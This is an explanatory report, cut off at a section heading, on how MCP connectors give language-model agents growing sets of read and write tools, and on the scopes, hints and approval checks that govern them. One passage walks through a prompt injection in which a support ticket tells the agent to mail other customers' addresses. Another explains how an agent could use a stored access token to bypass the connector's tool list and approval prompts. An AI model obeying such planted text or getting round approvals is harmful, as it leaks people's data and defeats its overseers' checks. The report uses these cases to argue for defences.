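# Risks from growing tool sets and write permissions in connectors for language-model agents

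## How a connector lets a language model act on a platform

A connector is software that lets an AI assistant or agent act on a user's behalf by calling the functions of a platform, such as a mailbox, code-hosting site, database, advertising account or help desk. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the outcome and chooses again until the task ends. Each function the connector offers the model is a tool, and the tools an agent can call in a session make up its tool set. A read tool returns data without changing anything on the platform, while a write tool creates, changes, sends or deletes something.

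Many connectors start with a few read tools, and their makers later add more, including write tools that can change data on the platform. If an agent picks the wrong ticket with a read tool, it produces a wrong summary, which the user may not notice. With a write tool, the same mistake could close the ticket of a customer who is still waiting for help. Reading is also risky, because an agent can copy private data it has read to a place where outsiders can see it.

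In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins that let ChatGPT call outside services. Function calling followed in June, letting developers describe functions to OpenAI's models and get back a structured request to run one. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) credits function calling and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with standardising how a model invokes a tool. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, and most connectors now offer their tools through it. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its current version, released on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

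### One request from start to finish

Two programs do most of the work. The host is the AI application, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that shows tools to the model and passes on its calls. The server is the program on the platform's side that lists the tools and carries out the calls. (In the specification, the part of the host that exchanges messages with a server has a name of its own, the client.)

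Suppose a support worker types "close ticket 41" into an assistant with a help-desk connector. The host needs to know what the server offers, so it sends a `tools/list` message. The server returns a list of definitions. One of them, shortened, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "close_ticket",
  "description": "Close a support ticket and email the customer",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
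    "properties": {
      "ticket_id": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["ticket_id"]
  }
}
```

The host puts the tool's name, description and input schema (the list of inputs and their types) into the model's context, the text the model works from. The code behind the tool stays on the server, so if the description didn't mention that the tool emails the customer, the model would have no information about the email before its first call.

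The model matches the request to the tool and generates a structured call, which the host sends on as a `tools/call` message:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "close_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket_id": 41 }
  }
}
```

Nothing happens on the help desk until the host sends that message. Before then, the model has only produced text, and the host can still show the call to the user or drop it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. Because the wording is "should" rather than "must", a host that never asks still conforms to the standard.

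The server checks the inputs and calls the platform, usually through the same programming interface (API) that other software uses. Dunkel cites a study by Mastouri and colleagues of 116 official MCP servers, in which 92% of the tools simply wrapped an existing API operation. In most cases, then, a connector gives a model access to the platform's existing operations. The developers who designed those operations probably expected the caller to be a program with fixed behaviour or a person looking at a screen.

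The result travels back the same way:

```json
{
  "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Ticket 41 closed." }],
  "isError": false
}
```

The host adds the server's response to the model's context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. If ticket 41 had not existed, the server would have set `isError` to true and described the problem in text so that the model could correct the call and try again. This helps with a mistyped date, but with a write tool, the agent can also respond to a failed call by immediately trying a different record, unless something makes it stop and ask.

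Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server can also respond to a call with `input_required` and a question for the user. The host then repeats the original call with the user's answer attached. In the protocol's announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, welcomed this as a way to confirm a query that would delete data. The same version removed the opening handshake and sessions used in earlier versions, and each request now includes everything the server needs to evaluate it.

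### How the list grows

The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's tool list to change after the user connects. The server can notify hosts that have subscribed to such changes, and those hosts then fetch the list again. Each list also has a lifetime, which tells the host how long it may reuse its copy (five minutes in the specification's example).

So the company behind the help-desk server can add a `delete_ticket` tool, and the agent may have it the same day without any action by the user. Some hosts give the model every tool a server offers. According to Cloudflare's *McpClient*, the web-infrastructure company's documentation for its agent toolkit, all of a server's tools become available automatically when an agent connects. Hosts differ in what they do with a tool that appears or changes after someone has approved the connector.

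Whether the new tool works at once also depends on what the user granted at the start.

### Access tokens and scopes

An access token is the credential that a connector sends with each request, in practice a long string of characters. Scopes are named permissions attached to the token, such as `files:read` or `files:write`. MCP takes tokens and scopes from OAuth, the web standard that lets a user give one program access to their account on another without sharing a password.

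Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a host gets an access token. The host first sends a request without a token, and the server rejects it and, ideally, names the scopes (permissions) it needs. The host then opens a browser window, the user signs in and agrees, and an authorization server issues the token. If the agent later attempts something the token does not cover, the server should return the error `insufficient_scope` and name the missing permission. The host can then ask the user to authorize a new token.

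When a host asks again, it should request the new scopes together with all the old ones, so that the agent does not lose permissions it needs elsewhere. The procedure has no step that removes a scope, so an agent that needed `tickets:delete` for a single clean-up in March may well still hold it in June.

If the server refuses the first request without naming any scopes, the host asks for every scope the server advertises. This does little harm when the server advertises only a short list of basic permissions, as it is meant to under the protocol. The Model Context Protocol security guidance lists advertising every scope the server supports as a common mistake. It warns that an attacker who obtains a leaked token with `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*` can immediately use the riskiest tools without triggering another prompt. The guidance recommends starting with low-risk read scopes and adding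 others when the agent first attempts something that needs them.

A connector commonly involves two credentials, one that gives the host access to the server and one that gives the server access to the platform. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the server must not pass the first credential through to the platform. The specification does not cover how the server gets the second (Stack Overflow, 2026). An operator can, for example, supply an API key in an environment variable, a setting that the server reads from the machine it runs on. The key can limit which functions and data the server reaches. If every user's calls go out under one such key, the platform checks the key's rights and cannot check those of the person who typed the request.

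### Four hints

A tool definition can also carry annotations, which describe how the tool behaves. MCP has had four yes-or-no hints since March 2025. The Model Context Protocol schema defines them and gives each a default for servers that leave it out:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
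| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds | true | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Treat the output with suspicion |

The annotations for whether a tool is destructive and whether it is safe to repeat apply only to tools that are not read-only. If a tool has no annotations, a host should assume that it writes, may destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

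Filling in the hints for `close_ticket` takes some judgement, and even an honest developer can get one wrong. The tool changes data, so `readOnlyHint` is false. It overwrites the ticket's status, but anyone can reopen the ticket, so developers would disagree about whether to mark it destructive. It is idempotent only if closing an already closed ticket doesn't send a second email. Because the email goes to a customer, `openWorldHint` should probably stay true.

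A dishonest server can declare `readOnlyHint: true` and delete files anyway, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote in a March review of the hints. The hint is a label in the tool's definition. The protocol doesn't check it against what the tool's code does, so a false hint doesn't make a call fail. Hosts must therefore treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a flag it cannot trust. The compromise was to call all the flags hints and let each host decide how much weight to give them.

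The hints still have some value. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably skip confirmation for its own read tools and require it for deletions. But many servers ship without annotations, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the pessimistic defaults. The maintainers point to controls that can provide a guarantee without relying on the hints, such as network restrictions or a sandbox, which confines a program to a closed-off environment.

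### The checks a call can meet

Between the model's "close ticket 41" and a closed ticket there can be five separate checks, which different people set in different places.

- The user's rights on the platform. If the support worker's own account cannot close billing tickets, an agent acting under that account cannot either. Salesforce's *Best Practices*, from the maker of customer-management software, describes this arrangement: every call runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection.
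- The token's scopes. The worker may have the right to close tickets and still have granted the connector only `tickets:read`.
- The tools exposed. A server can leave a function out altogether. Salesforce offers ready-made servers for reading records, for creating and updating without deleting, for deleting only, and for everything.
- The organisation's policy. An administrator can decide which staff may connect to which servers and, in some hosts, which tools they may use. A policy can also set conditions, for instance that no destructive tool runs without approval.
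- Approval, meaning a person's confirmation before the call runs. A person can give it for one call or as a standing permission. After a standing permission, nobody looks at the individual call any more.

A call runs only if every check in place allows it, but some checks are often missing. Authorization is optional in MCP, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found in July 2026 that 91.8% of 414 audited servers on the public internet had no OAuth. This figure is a poor guide to connectors for private accounts, because a server that reports the weather to anyone who asks hardly needs OAuth, and some of the others may use a different kind of key. Across a larger group of 640 servers, the audit also found 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls, which is harder to justify.

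The checks are not interchangeable, and Salesforce advises against using one layer to make up for gaps in another.

Suppose the user's account can delete tickets and the platform token carries a `tickets:delete` scope because the user clicked through a broad permission request. The server lists three tools: `search_tickets`, `get_ticket` and `close_ticket`. If the user asks the agent to delete ticket 41, none of these tools can do it, and if the model calls a nonexistent `delete_ticket` tool anyway, the server returns an "Unknown tool" error. The tool list therefore prevents a deletion that the user's rights and the token both allow.

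Suppose the agent can also run commands on the user's computer, as coding agents do, and the platform token is stored there in a file or environment variable. The agent can read the token and send its own deletion request directly to the help desk's API. That request doesn't pass through the server, so the tool list doesn't restrict it and the connector's approval prompt never appears. The platform confirms that the user's rights and the token's scopes allow the deletion, then deletes the ticket. According to the Model Context Protocol page on security, requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the receiving system. The same is true of requests from an agent that is only trying to be helpful.

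The outcome is milder if the agent finds the other token, which gives the host access to the server. The agent could then call the server directly and bypass the host's confirmations, but it would still have only three tools.

### Least privilege

The remedy for the broad token is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). It is one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit if a question of misuse arises.

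Applied to the help desk, the principle means issuing a token without `tickets:delete`, so that an agent that finds the token can't use it to delete tickets. Several methods can limit a connector to read-only access, and they differ in how much they depend on the server behaving correctly.

The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to the programs of 1975. Someone can list in advance the permissions a payroll program needs, but an assistant's tasks depend on what the user types next, so whoever sets its permissions has to guess. Each missing permission interrupts the user with another request, which makes it tempting to grant everything at the start.

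Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, applies to hosts that switch on every tool they find. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should deny access unless someone has permitted it. A mistake in such a system tends to block legitimate access, and people soon complain, whereas a mistake in a system that allows access unless someone has excluded it lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. A host that makes each newly listed tool available, and leaves the user to turn off unwanted ones, allows access by default.

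### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This is possible because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of a ticket all reach the model as text. As the Model Context Protocol maintainers put it in March 2026, models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

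The customer who opened ticket 41 might have added an instruction below an ordinary complaint, telling whoever closes the ticket to first look up the last ten customers and include their addresses in the reply. The agent calls a read tool to fetch the ticket. If it obeys the instruction, it calls a second read tool to get the addresses and a write tool to send them. The support worker is allowed to do both, the token covers both, and the server lists both tools. If the worker gave standing permission for replies, no prompt appears. All five checks can pass because they cover who is asking and for which function, but not whether the instruction came from the customer's text.

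The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Researchers have demonstrated it with a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the three parts can come from three companies, none of which offers a dangerous set by itself. The maintainers give the example of a tool named `search_emails`, whose risk depends on the agent's other tools.

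To guard against instructions planted in outside material, a host can treat a session as tainted once the agent has read such material, and require approval from then on for any action that sends or deletes something. Least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions it needs, also limits the damage, but it doesn't keep the agent from reading a planted instruction. An agent without delete permission may still try to follow the instruction with the tools it has.

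## What a survey of 177,000 published tools shows

Tools that change something rose from 27% of agent-tool downloads in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calculated these shares for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The survey covers 177,436 tools, and Stein describes it as the largest dataset of its kind.

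### How Stein counted and sorted the tools

Stein started with 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub searches and Smithery, an online directory of servers. Removing duplicates, repositories that no GitHub user had starred, and pages that only described or linked to servers left 19,388. Stein took the tools from each server's README, the introductory page of a code repository, so the survey covers the tools that developers document, which can differ from the list a running server returns.

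A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools directly change something outside the agent, such as a file or an inbox. To check the sorting, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items, and they agreed with the model's choice of group 81% of the time.

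An action tool is roughly a write tool, but running a Python script counts as an action even if the script only adds up a column of numbers, and a tool that saves notes to an agent's memory counts as reasoning. The action category also doesn't separate changes that can be undone, such as renaming a file, from those that can't, such as sending a cryptocurrency payment.

To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download figures from npm and PyPI, the main package libraries for JavaScript and Python. Download figures existed for 3,854 of the servers, which together offer 42,498 tools.

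### What people download

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (from any of the groups above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Write tools account for most downloads, even though developers publish more read tools. Among servers from registered companies, such as PayPal and GitHub, write tools' share of downloads rose from 21% to 71% over the period studied, a larger increase than across all servers.

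Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent work in an open-ended environment, for example by controlling a web browser, as Microsoft's Playwright server does, or running commands on a computer. These tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. The labels for general-purpose tools are less reliable, since human checkers agreed with the model only 72% of the time.

A connector to a single platform is usually narrow-purpose by Stein's definition, and narrow-purpose tools had shifted less towards writing than tools overall. Action tools made up roughly 40% of narrow-purpose downloads, compared with 65% of all downloads. The 40% is derived from Stein's finding that action tools made up 94% of general-purpose downloads. Subtracting those from the total leaves about 22 of the 55 percentage points that belong to narrow-purpose tools.

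Everything Stein measured grew quickly:

| Measure | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | about 4,900 | about 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 | 14 million |
| Servers with payment tools | 47 | 1,578 |
| Share of new servers with signs of AI help | 6% | 62% |

In a trial with UK financial authorities, Stein counted payment servers to show how regulators could spot payments by agents early. Stein describes these servers as able to execute payments, but the count covers servers with any payment tools, and the lowest level of the scale behind it is for servers that only display invoices or past payments. The number of payment servers grew 34-fold, close to the 36-fold growth in tools overall, so payments probably didn't become a much larger share of the ecosystem.

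Stein matched action tools to occupations, then ranked the occupations by stakes, using a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration, but high-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than that pattern predicts.

Stein identified servers built with AI help by looking for traces that coding agents leave in a repository, such as a co-author line or a configuration file like `CLAUDE.md`. About 28% of all servers had such traces from their first month, and these servers held 36% of the tools, or about 12 tools per server, compared with 8 for the others. Coding agents make it easy to wrap one more operation of an existing API, which may explain part of the difference, though Stein did not test this or check whether the extra tools write data.

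### What the download figures miss

A download shows that a person or an automated system installed a server, but not that an agent called any of its tools, so Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. Suppose 1,000 people install a server with five read tools, and another 1,000 install one with five read tools and fifteen write tools. The method records 10,000 read uses and 15,000 write uses, a write share of 60%, even if no agent calls a write tool.

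Thirteen servers, the top 1%, account for 79.3% of npm downloads, so one wrong label among them, or a burst of interest in one browser-control server, could shift the whole trend.

The download data leave out most of the connectors that ordinary users encounter. When someone turns on a ready-made connector in Claude or ChatGPT, they don't install a package, because the server is already running elsewhere. Stein accepts that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. They may still be an early sign of which tools will reach everyone else. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar connectors in April and August 2025.

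Stein captured each server only once, which is the data's biggest gap for studying how connectors grow. The record dates from 1 October 2025 for servers that existed before that month and from 1 February 2026 for newer ones. If a server launched in January 2025 with three read tools and gained ten write tools that summer, the data would show all thirteen from January onwards.

So the rise from 27% to 65% comes entirely from new servers and changes in which servers people install, not from growth within individual servers. If servers tended to gain write tools as they aged, the true share in late 2024 was lower than 27%.

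### Servers on the open internet

Internet scans can find remote servers that package downloads miss. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including logs of web security certificates, MCP directories and search engines for internet-connected machines. In four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, a program sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept those that gave a valid reply. This confirmed 640 servers, 414 of which went through automated security tests.

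That selection helps explain why 91.8% of tested servers lacked OAuth. Servers that demanded credentials in reply to the opening message dropped out before the tests, so the sample leans towards servers that accept anonymous connections. A much smaller share required no credential of any kind. In Padilla's run of 21 July, 106 of 464 confirmed servers, or 23%, let anyone call their tools.

A larger scan found a higher share of servers without authentication. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 28,715 addresses and confirmed 7,973 live servers. About 41% exposed their tools with no authentication, 30% used OAuth and 29% relied on a fixed token or API key. The two scans drew on different sources and neither reached every server, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate that between a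 quarter and two-fifths of servers lack authentication.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations that gave access to nothing sensitive. But one was a company's internal customer database that its operator had mistakenly put online without authentication. Using only read tools, anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

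Padilla's tests also found read tools that could do more than their descriptions suggested. One server's document search passed the user's text straight into a database query, so a specially written search could return records it should have left out. Another server's tool for fetching web pages would also send requests to an internal address where cloud providers keep credentials. Padilla inferred this from a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of the normal 0.3, and did not retrieve any credentials. In all, Padilla filed 68 vulnerability reports.

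The figure of 687 tools that could run system commands calls for more caution, because Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and inputs (`bash_execute` is a typical name). Padilla sent nothing beyond harmless test commands and did not break into any machines to confirm that the tools worked as they appeared to.

A server that requires OAuth can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 servers that used it, and every one had at least one flaw in how it handled sign-in or permissions. They found 325 flaws in total, and many could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account.

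### The same servers over time

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all hosts automatically made available the tools that a server added later, so the number of tools at launch is a poor guide to what an agent can do after a few months.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a history of individual tool sets. It covers 9,273 past versions of 515 servers from npm, with 6,436 distinct tools. The average number of tools per server rose from version to version, as did the number of inputs and the length of the descriptions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools their servers started with and retired another 22.1%. Adding a tool was among the most common changes.

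This is good evidence that connectors tend to grow. But Liu and colleagues did not separate read tools from write tools, so their data can't show how often a read-only server later gained write tools. They also had to drop many servers whose old versions no longer ran.

The same paper tests how such changes affect agents. A language model rewrote 123 working servers by adding, altering and removing tools in ways that copied real updates, and agents then attempted 201 tasks on the original and changed versions. Task completion scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since overtaken by newer models. Additions and modifications caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. The experiment left out servers that need an API key, which is a limitation because Liu and colleagues note that companies usually maintain those servers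 and update them more often.

Many remote servers don't last long enough to build up a history. Padilla could no longer reach 193 of 464 servers three days after confirming them. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months and found that the share working fell more slowly, from 72.7% to 52.0%. Padilla's figure probably includes many temporary outages, since some of these servers run on developers' laptops or on hosting that restarts often.

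Two other studies follow the official MCP registry, a public catalogue where developers list servers under fixed names. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 registered servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. Kraishan calls the changes at 40.6% of them silent because the server's description or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same.

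Most of those servers had rewritten their description, which is often harmless. Another 370 servers, some of which had also changed their description, had kept their name but moved to a different host. A user who has already installed such a server gets no notice of the move and cannot tell a routine migration from a takeover. Kraishan believes most of the moves were routine.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 copies of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, as it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days. Among servers that appeared in enough copies to follow, three-quarters never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Kraishan's higher figure of 51.1% leaves out every server with a single version. The servers that changed in Kraishan's data make up about a fifth of the whole registry,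 which is close to Bharti's result.

Neither study can detect tools added to an existing server. The registry stores a server's description, packages and address but no tool definitions, so a remote server could add twenty write tools without changing its entry.

Pinning a server to one version gives only partial protection. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent test inputs to 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of the 59 tools changed their responses even though the version numbers stayed the same.

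There are still few records of which tools a connector had at each version. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a public dataset that links servers to their tools and development records, lists version-by-version tool records as future work. Connectors with a public development history, such as GitHub's, show most clearly how a single connector grows.

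## GitHub's connector and the cost of a large tool set

GitHub is a site where developers store code in repositories, report problems in issues and propose changes in pull requests. It released its official MCP server on 4 April 2025, taking over a popular one that Anthropic had built (GitHub, 2025). The new version did everything the old one did and added code-scanning alerts and a `get_me` tool, which identifies the account in use so that the model can answer a request like "show me my private repos".

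Three months later, the server's README of 11 July 2025 listed 73 tools (GitHub, 2025). Twenty-nine of them were write tools, including ones that merge a pull request, delete a file and start an automated workflow. The README of 17 June 2026 lists 83 tools, including 30 write tools (GitHub, 2026).

| | July 2025 (version 0.7.0) | June 2026 (version 1.4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 73 | 83 |
| Write tools | 29 (40%) | 30 (36%) |
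| Separate write operations | 29 | at least 49 |
| Tools on by default | 73 | 41 |
| Write tools on by default | 29 | 16 |

These figures are for the local server, which users run on their own machines. GitHub's hosted version has four more tools, including one that directs a coding agent to write a pull request.

The number of write tools rose by only one in eleven months because GitHub was merging tools as well as adding them. A merged tool has a `method` input that selects one of several operations. For example, `label_write` can create, update or delete a label. If each named method counts as one operation, the agent could make at least 49 kinds of change in June 2026, up from 29 the year before.

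### How the list grew and shrank

GitHub steadily added tools for teams, releases, security advisories and starred repositories in 2025, according to *Releases*, its notes for each version. The tools for Projects, GitHub's planning boards, gained write access in one release. Version 0.16.0 introduced three read-only tools. Version 0.17.0 added three more, along with tools to add, update and delete items. GitHub withdrew the update tool in 0.17.1 because its input definition caused errors, then restored it in 0.18.0.

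Some tools gained abilities without changing their names. In version 0.14.0, `create_repository` gained the ability to create repositories in an organisation as well as in the user's own account. In August, GitHub (2025) extended `update_pull_request` to request reviews from other people. A user who had already given either tool standing approval could easily have missed the change.

The large cuts came in October. On the 14th, GitHub (2025) reduced the default configuration to the five most-used groups of tools and merged six tools for reading pull requests into one. Two weeks later, GitHub (2025) also merged the tools for reviews, issues and sub-issues. Five merged tools had now replaced 19 old ones.

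In November 2025, the README from GitHub still listed 14 tools for Actions, GitHub's automation service, and nine for Projects. By June 2026, these had become four and three. The total must therefore have passed 90 before it fell back to 83. The Projects merger alone saved about 23,000 tokens, as GitHub (2026) reported in January. (Tokens in this sense are the short pieces of text in which models measure their context. They have nothing to do with access tokens, the credentials.)

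GitHub kept read and write tools separate when it merged tools, so a host can still let `issue_read` run freely and ask before `issue_write`. But the merge removed the separation between mild and destructive writes. When the review tools were separate, a user could permanently approve the one that drafts a review and still get a prompt for the one that deletes a draft. `pull_request_review_write` now does both, and a host that remembers approvals by tool name would run the deletion without asking once the user had permanently approved the tool. MCP's hints apply to a whole tool, so they can't mark one method as destructive and another as harmless. The host would have to read the `method` value in each call to distinguish them.

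The smaller default set is a clearer gain, although combining tools also makes this reduction look larger than it is. The number of write tools on by default fell from 29 to 16, but those 16 cover at least 23 operations. They still include merging a pull request, deleting a file and pushing several files at once.

### Why tools accumulate

Most connector tools wrap one function of an existing API. Dunkel reports that GitHub's main API has more than 900 endpoints, the addresses at which a program can request an operation. Dunkel also cites Mastouri and colleagues' finding that the median official server covers only 19% of the operations available to it. Developers who want to add tools therefore usually have many operations left to choose from.

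Users also ask for more tools. In the conference talk *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*, Sam Morrow, who leads the development of GitHub's server, said that adding the tools users requested made their agents worse (Morrow, 2026). Each request is reasonable because the person asking needs the tool, but the harm falls on every user who has it loaded.

Removing a tool is harder than adding one because people put tool names in configuration files, and GitHub's server fails to start if one of those names doesn't exist. GitHub therefore keeps old names working as aliases after it renames a tool. It listed the smaller default set as a breaking change, even though users could switch everything back on.

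New versions have continued to add tools. StackScout's *Issue 2026-04-25* (2026), a digest for software developers, reports that version 1.0.0 was released on 16 April 2026 with finer-grained tools for issue fields.

### One session with 232 tools

A user who connects several platforms gets the tools of all of them. Simon Willison's *Codex Tool Reference* (2026) lists the tools in one session of Codex, OpenAI's agent, as of 31 August 2026. The session had 232 tools in 24 categories, and 89 of them (38%) were for GitHub. Another 23 were for building and hosting websites, 21 for Gmail, 15 for Google Calendar, 11 under the heading "Pets" and nine for the property site Zillow.

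The 89 GitHub tools are more than twice the 41 that GitHub's server turns on by default. A platform can turn on fewer tools by default, but the user's total number of tools also depends on what the host offers and what else the user has connected. The inventory lists every tool the session could call, which may be more than the model had in its context at once.

### Definitions fill the context

The definitions in a large tool set use up the model's context, and having more tools makes the model more likely to choose the wrong one. A wrong choice does more damage if the tool has write access.

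The best measurements of the first effect come from *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026). Li, Song and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud gave models tools for managing cloud networks and servers until no more would fit.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Most tools that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 million | 774 |
| Qwen-Plus | 1 million | 627 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 270 |
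| Qwen3-Max | 256,000 | 198 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 125 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 98 |

At those limits, a model has no room left for the user's request or the results of its calls, so the practical maximum is lower. A single Alibaba security product has more than 921 operations, too many for any of the six models. Newer models have replaced most of the six, and the exact limits have probably changed.

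The host sends the tool definitions again each time the model chooses a tool. One routine network task took about ten rounds with 60 tools loaded, and each round used between 27,100 tokens (GPT-5.2) and 92,924 (Claude Opus 4.5). Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so the whole task cost between $0.06 and $1.00. Delays were a bigger problem than cost. With 120 tools, Qwen3-Max took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its inputs, and with 180 tools it took more than 200 seconds.

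The number of tools is only a rough guide to how much context they take up. Alibaba's 120 network tools used 166,000 tokens in the Qwen models, or nearly 1,400 per tool. Dunkel's catalogue of 1,833 tools comes to 142,000 tokens, or about 77 per tool. A connector with 40 long definitions can therefore take up more context than one with 400 short ones.

### The model picks the wrong tool

As Li and colleagues added tools, the models chose unsuitable ones more often and made more calls with malformed inputs. The share of tasks in which a model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. The team compares this to language models' known tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long text.

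These results may overstate the effect in a typical connector, because the group that produced them had built a product to solve the problem and tested tools with unusually long definitions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on changing tool sets, removing redundant tools barely changed agents' scores. A few spare tools probably do little harm, and the decline that Alibaba measured may begin only when definitions fill much of the context.

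Similar tools can also cause errors. GitHub's June 2026 README describes `issue_write` as creating or updating an issue or a pull request, but `update_pull_request` also edits pull requests. Merging similar tools removes some of these overlaps, but the agent must then make part of the choice in the tool's inputs. If it calls `discussion_comment_write` with the method `delete` instead of `update`, it has picked the right tool but deleted a comment it should have edited. A test that checks only the tool's name would mark that call correct.

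### A wrong pick that writes

If a model fails to call any tool, the user usually notices that nothing happened, but a wrong write can go unnoticed until someone needs the data it changed. Li and colleagues' published results do not separate wrong reads from wrong writes, so their error rates alone are not enough to estimate how much damage a larger tool set would cause.

A rough calculation shows why removing write tools prevents more unwanted changes than presenting the tools better. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and picks the wrong tool in 20. If the errors spread evenly across GitHub's 83 tools, about seven would land on a write tool. Better presentation might halve the error rate, leaving three or four unwanted changes. Removing the write tools would leave none, even if the agent still made 20 mistakes.

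The harm also depends on the inputs. One of the 44 skills (sets of written instructions for the agent) in Willison's Codex session covers messages and invitations. It requires the agent to identify exactly who a first name or "everyone" refers to before sending anything, and to ask the user if that is unclear. If the agent looked up the wrong colleague with a read tool, it could try again.

### Limits set by the host

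Some hosts cap the number of tools. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, allows at most 128 per agent, and Microsoft recommends 25 to 30, according to Zuplo's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*. That compatibility guide cites Microsoft's documentation and was last checked on 31 July 2026. GitHub's full list of 83 tools is under the cap, but even its default set of 41 exceeds the recommendation. The 232 tools in the Codex session would exceed the cap.

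A cap on the number of tools doesn't distinguish between read and write tools, so an agent with 25 write tools satisfies Microsoft's recommendation. The cap also applies to each agent separately. An agent in Copilot Studio can pass work to child agents, each of which can have up to 128 tools of its own. Splitting the tools among agents keeps each list short without reducing what the agents can do together.

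### Which remedies limit what an agent can do

Developers have several ways to keep a large tool set manageable. The methods in the first five rows all shorten the model's tool list, but only two of them block write calls that would otherwise succeed.

| Remedy | Blocks writes through the connector? | Blocks writes made directly with the access token? |
|---|---|---|
| Named groups of tools | Only tools outside the chosen groups | No |
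| Read-only mode | Yes | No |
| Hiding tools the access token cannot use | No, the platform already refuses those calls | No |
| Searching for tools on demand | No | No |
| Code that calls the tools | No | No |
| An access token with fewer permissions | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters when an agent can find the access token and bypass the server. Later experiments address the separate problem of choosing permissions to suit each task.

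### Named groups and read-only mode

GitHub sorts its tools into named groups called toolsets. The user lists the wanted groups in the connector's configuration, for example `repos,issues`. The server then offers only the tools in those groups, so the host never receives the definitions of the rest.

A group can contain more tools than a task needs. Someone who wants only to read files and pull requests would load 27 tools by turning on the two relevant groups. In December, GitHub (2025) therefore let users select individual tools, so this person could load only `get_file_contents` and `pull_request_read`. Loading three to ten of the most-used tools took up 60% to 90% less context than loading the default groups.

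The tools are grouped by subject, not by risk. The `repos` group contains both `get_file_contents` and `delete_file`, so a user who enables it to read files also enables the tool that deletes them. Read-only mode removes every write tool, whatever its group, even one the user has requested by name. In the June 2026 default set, this leaves 25 tools, which happens to be within Copilot Studio's recommended range.

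Read-only mode depends on the server applying the setting correctly. The notes for version 0.19.0 include a fix to how an environment variable turns the mode on. After turning it on, an administrator may want to check the list of tools the server actually returns.

### Hiding tools the access token cannot use

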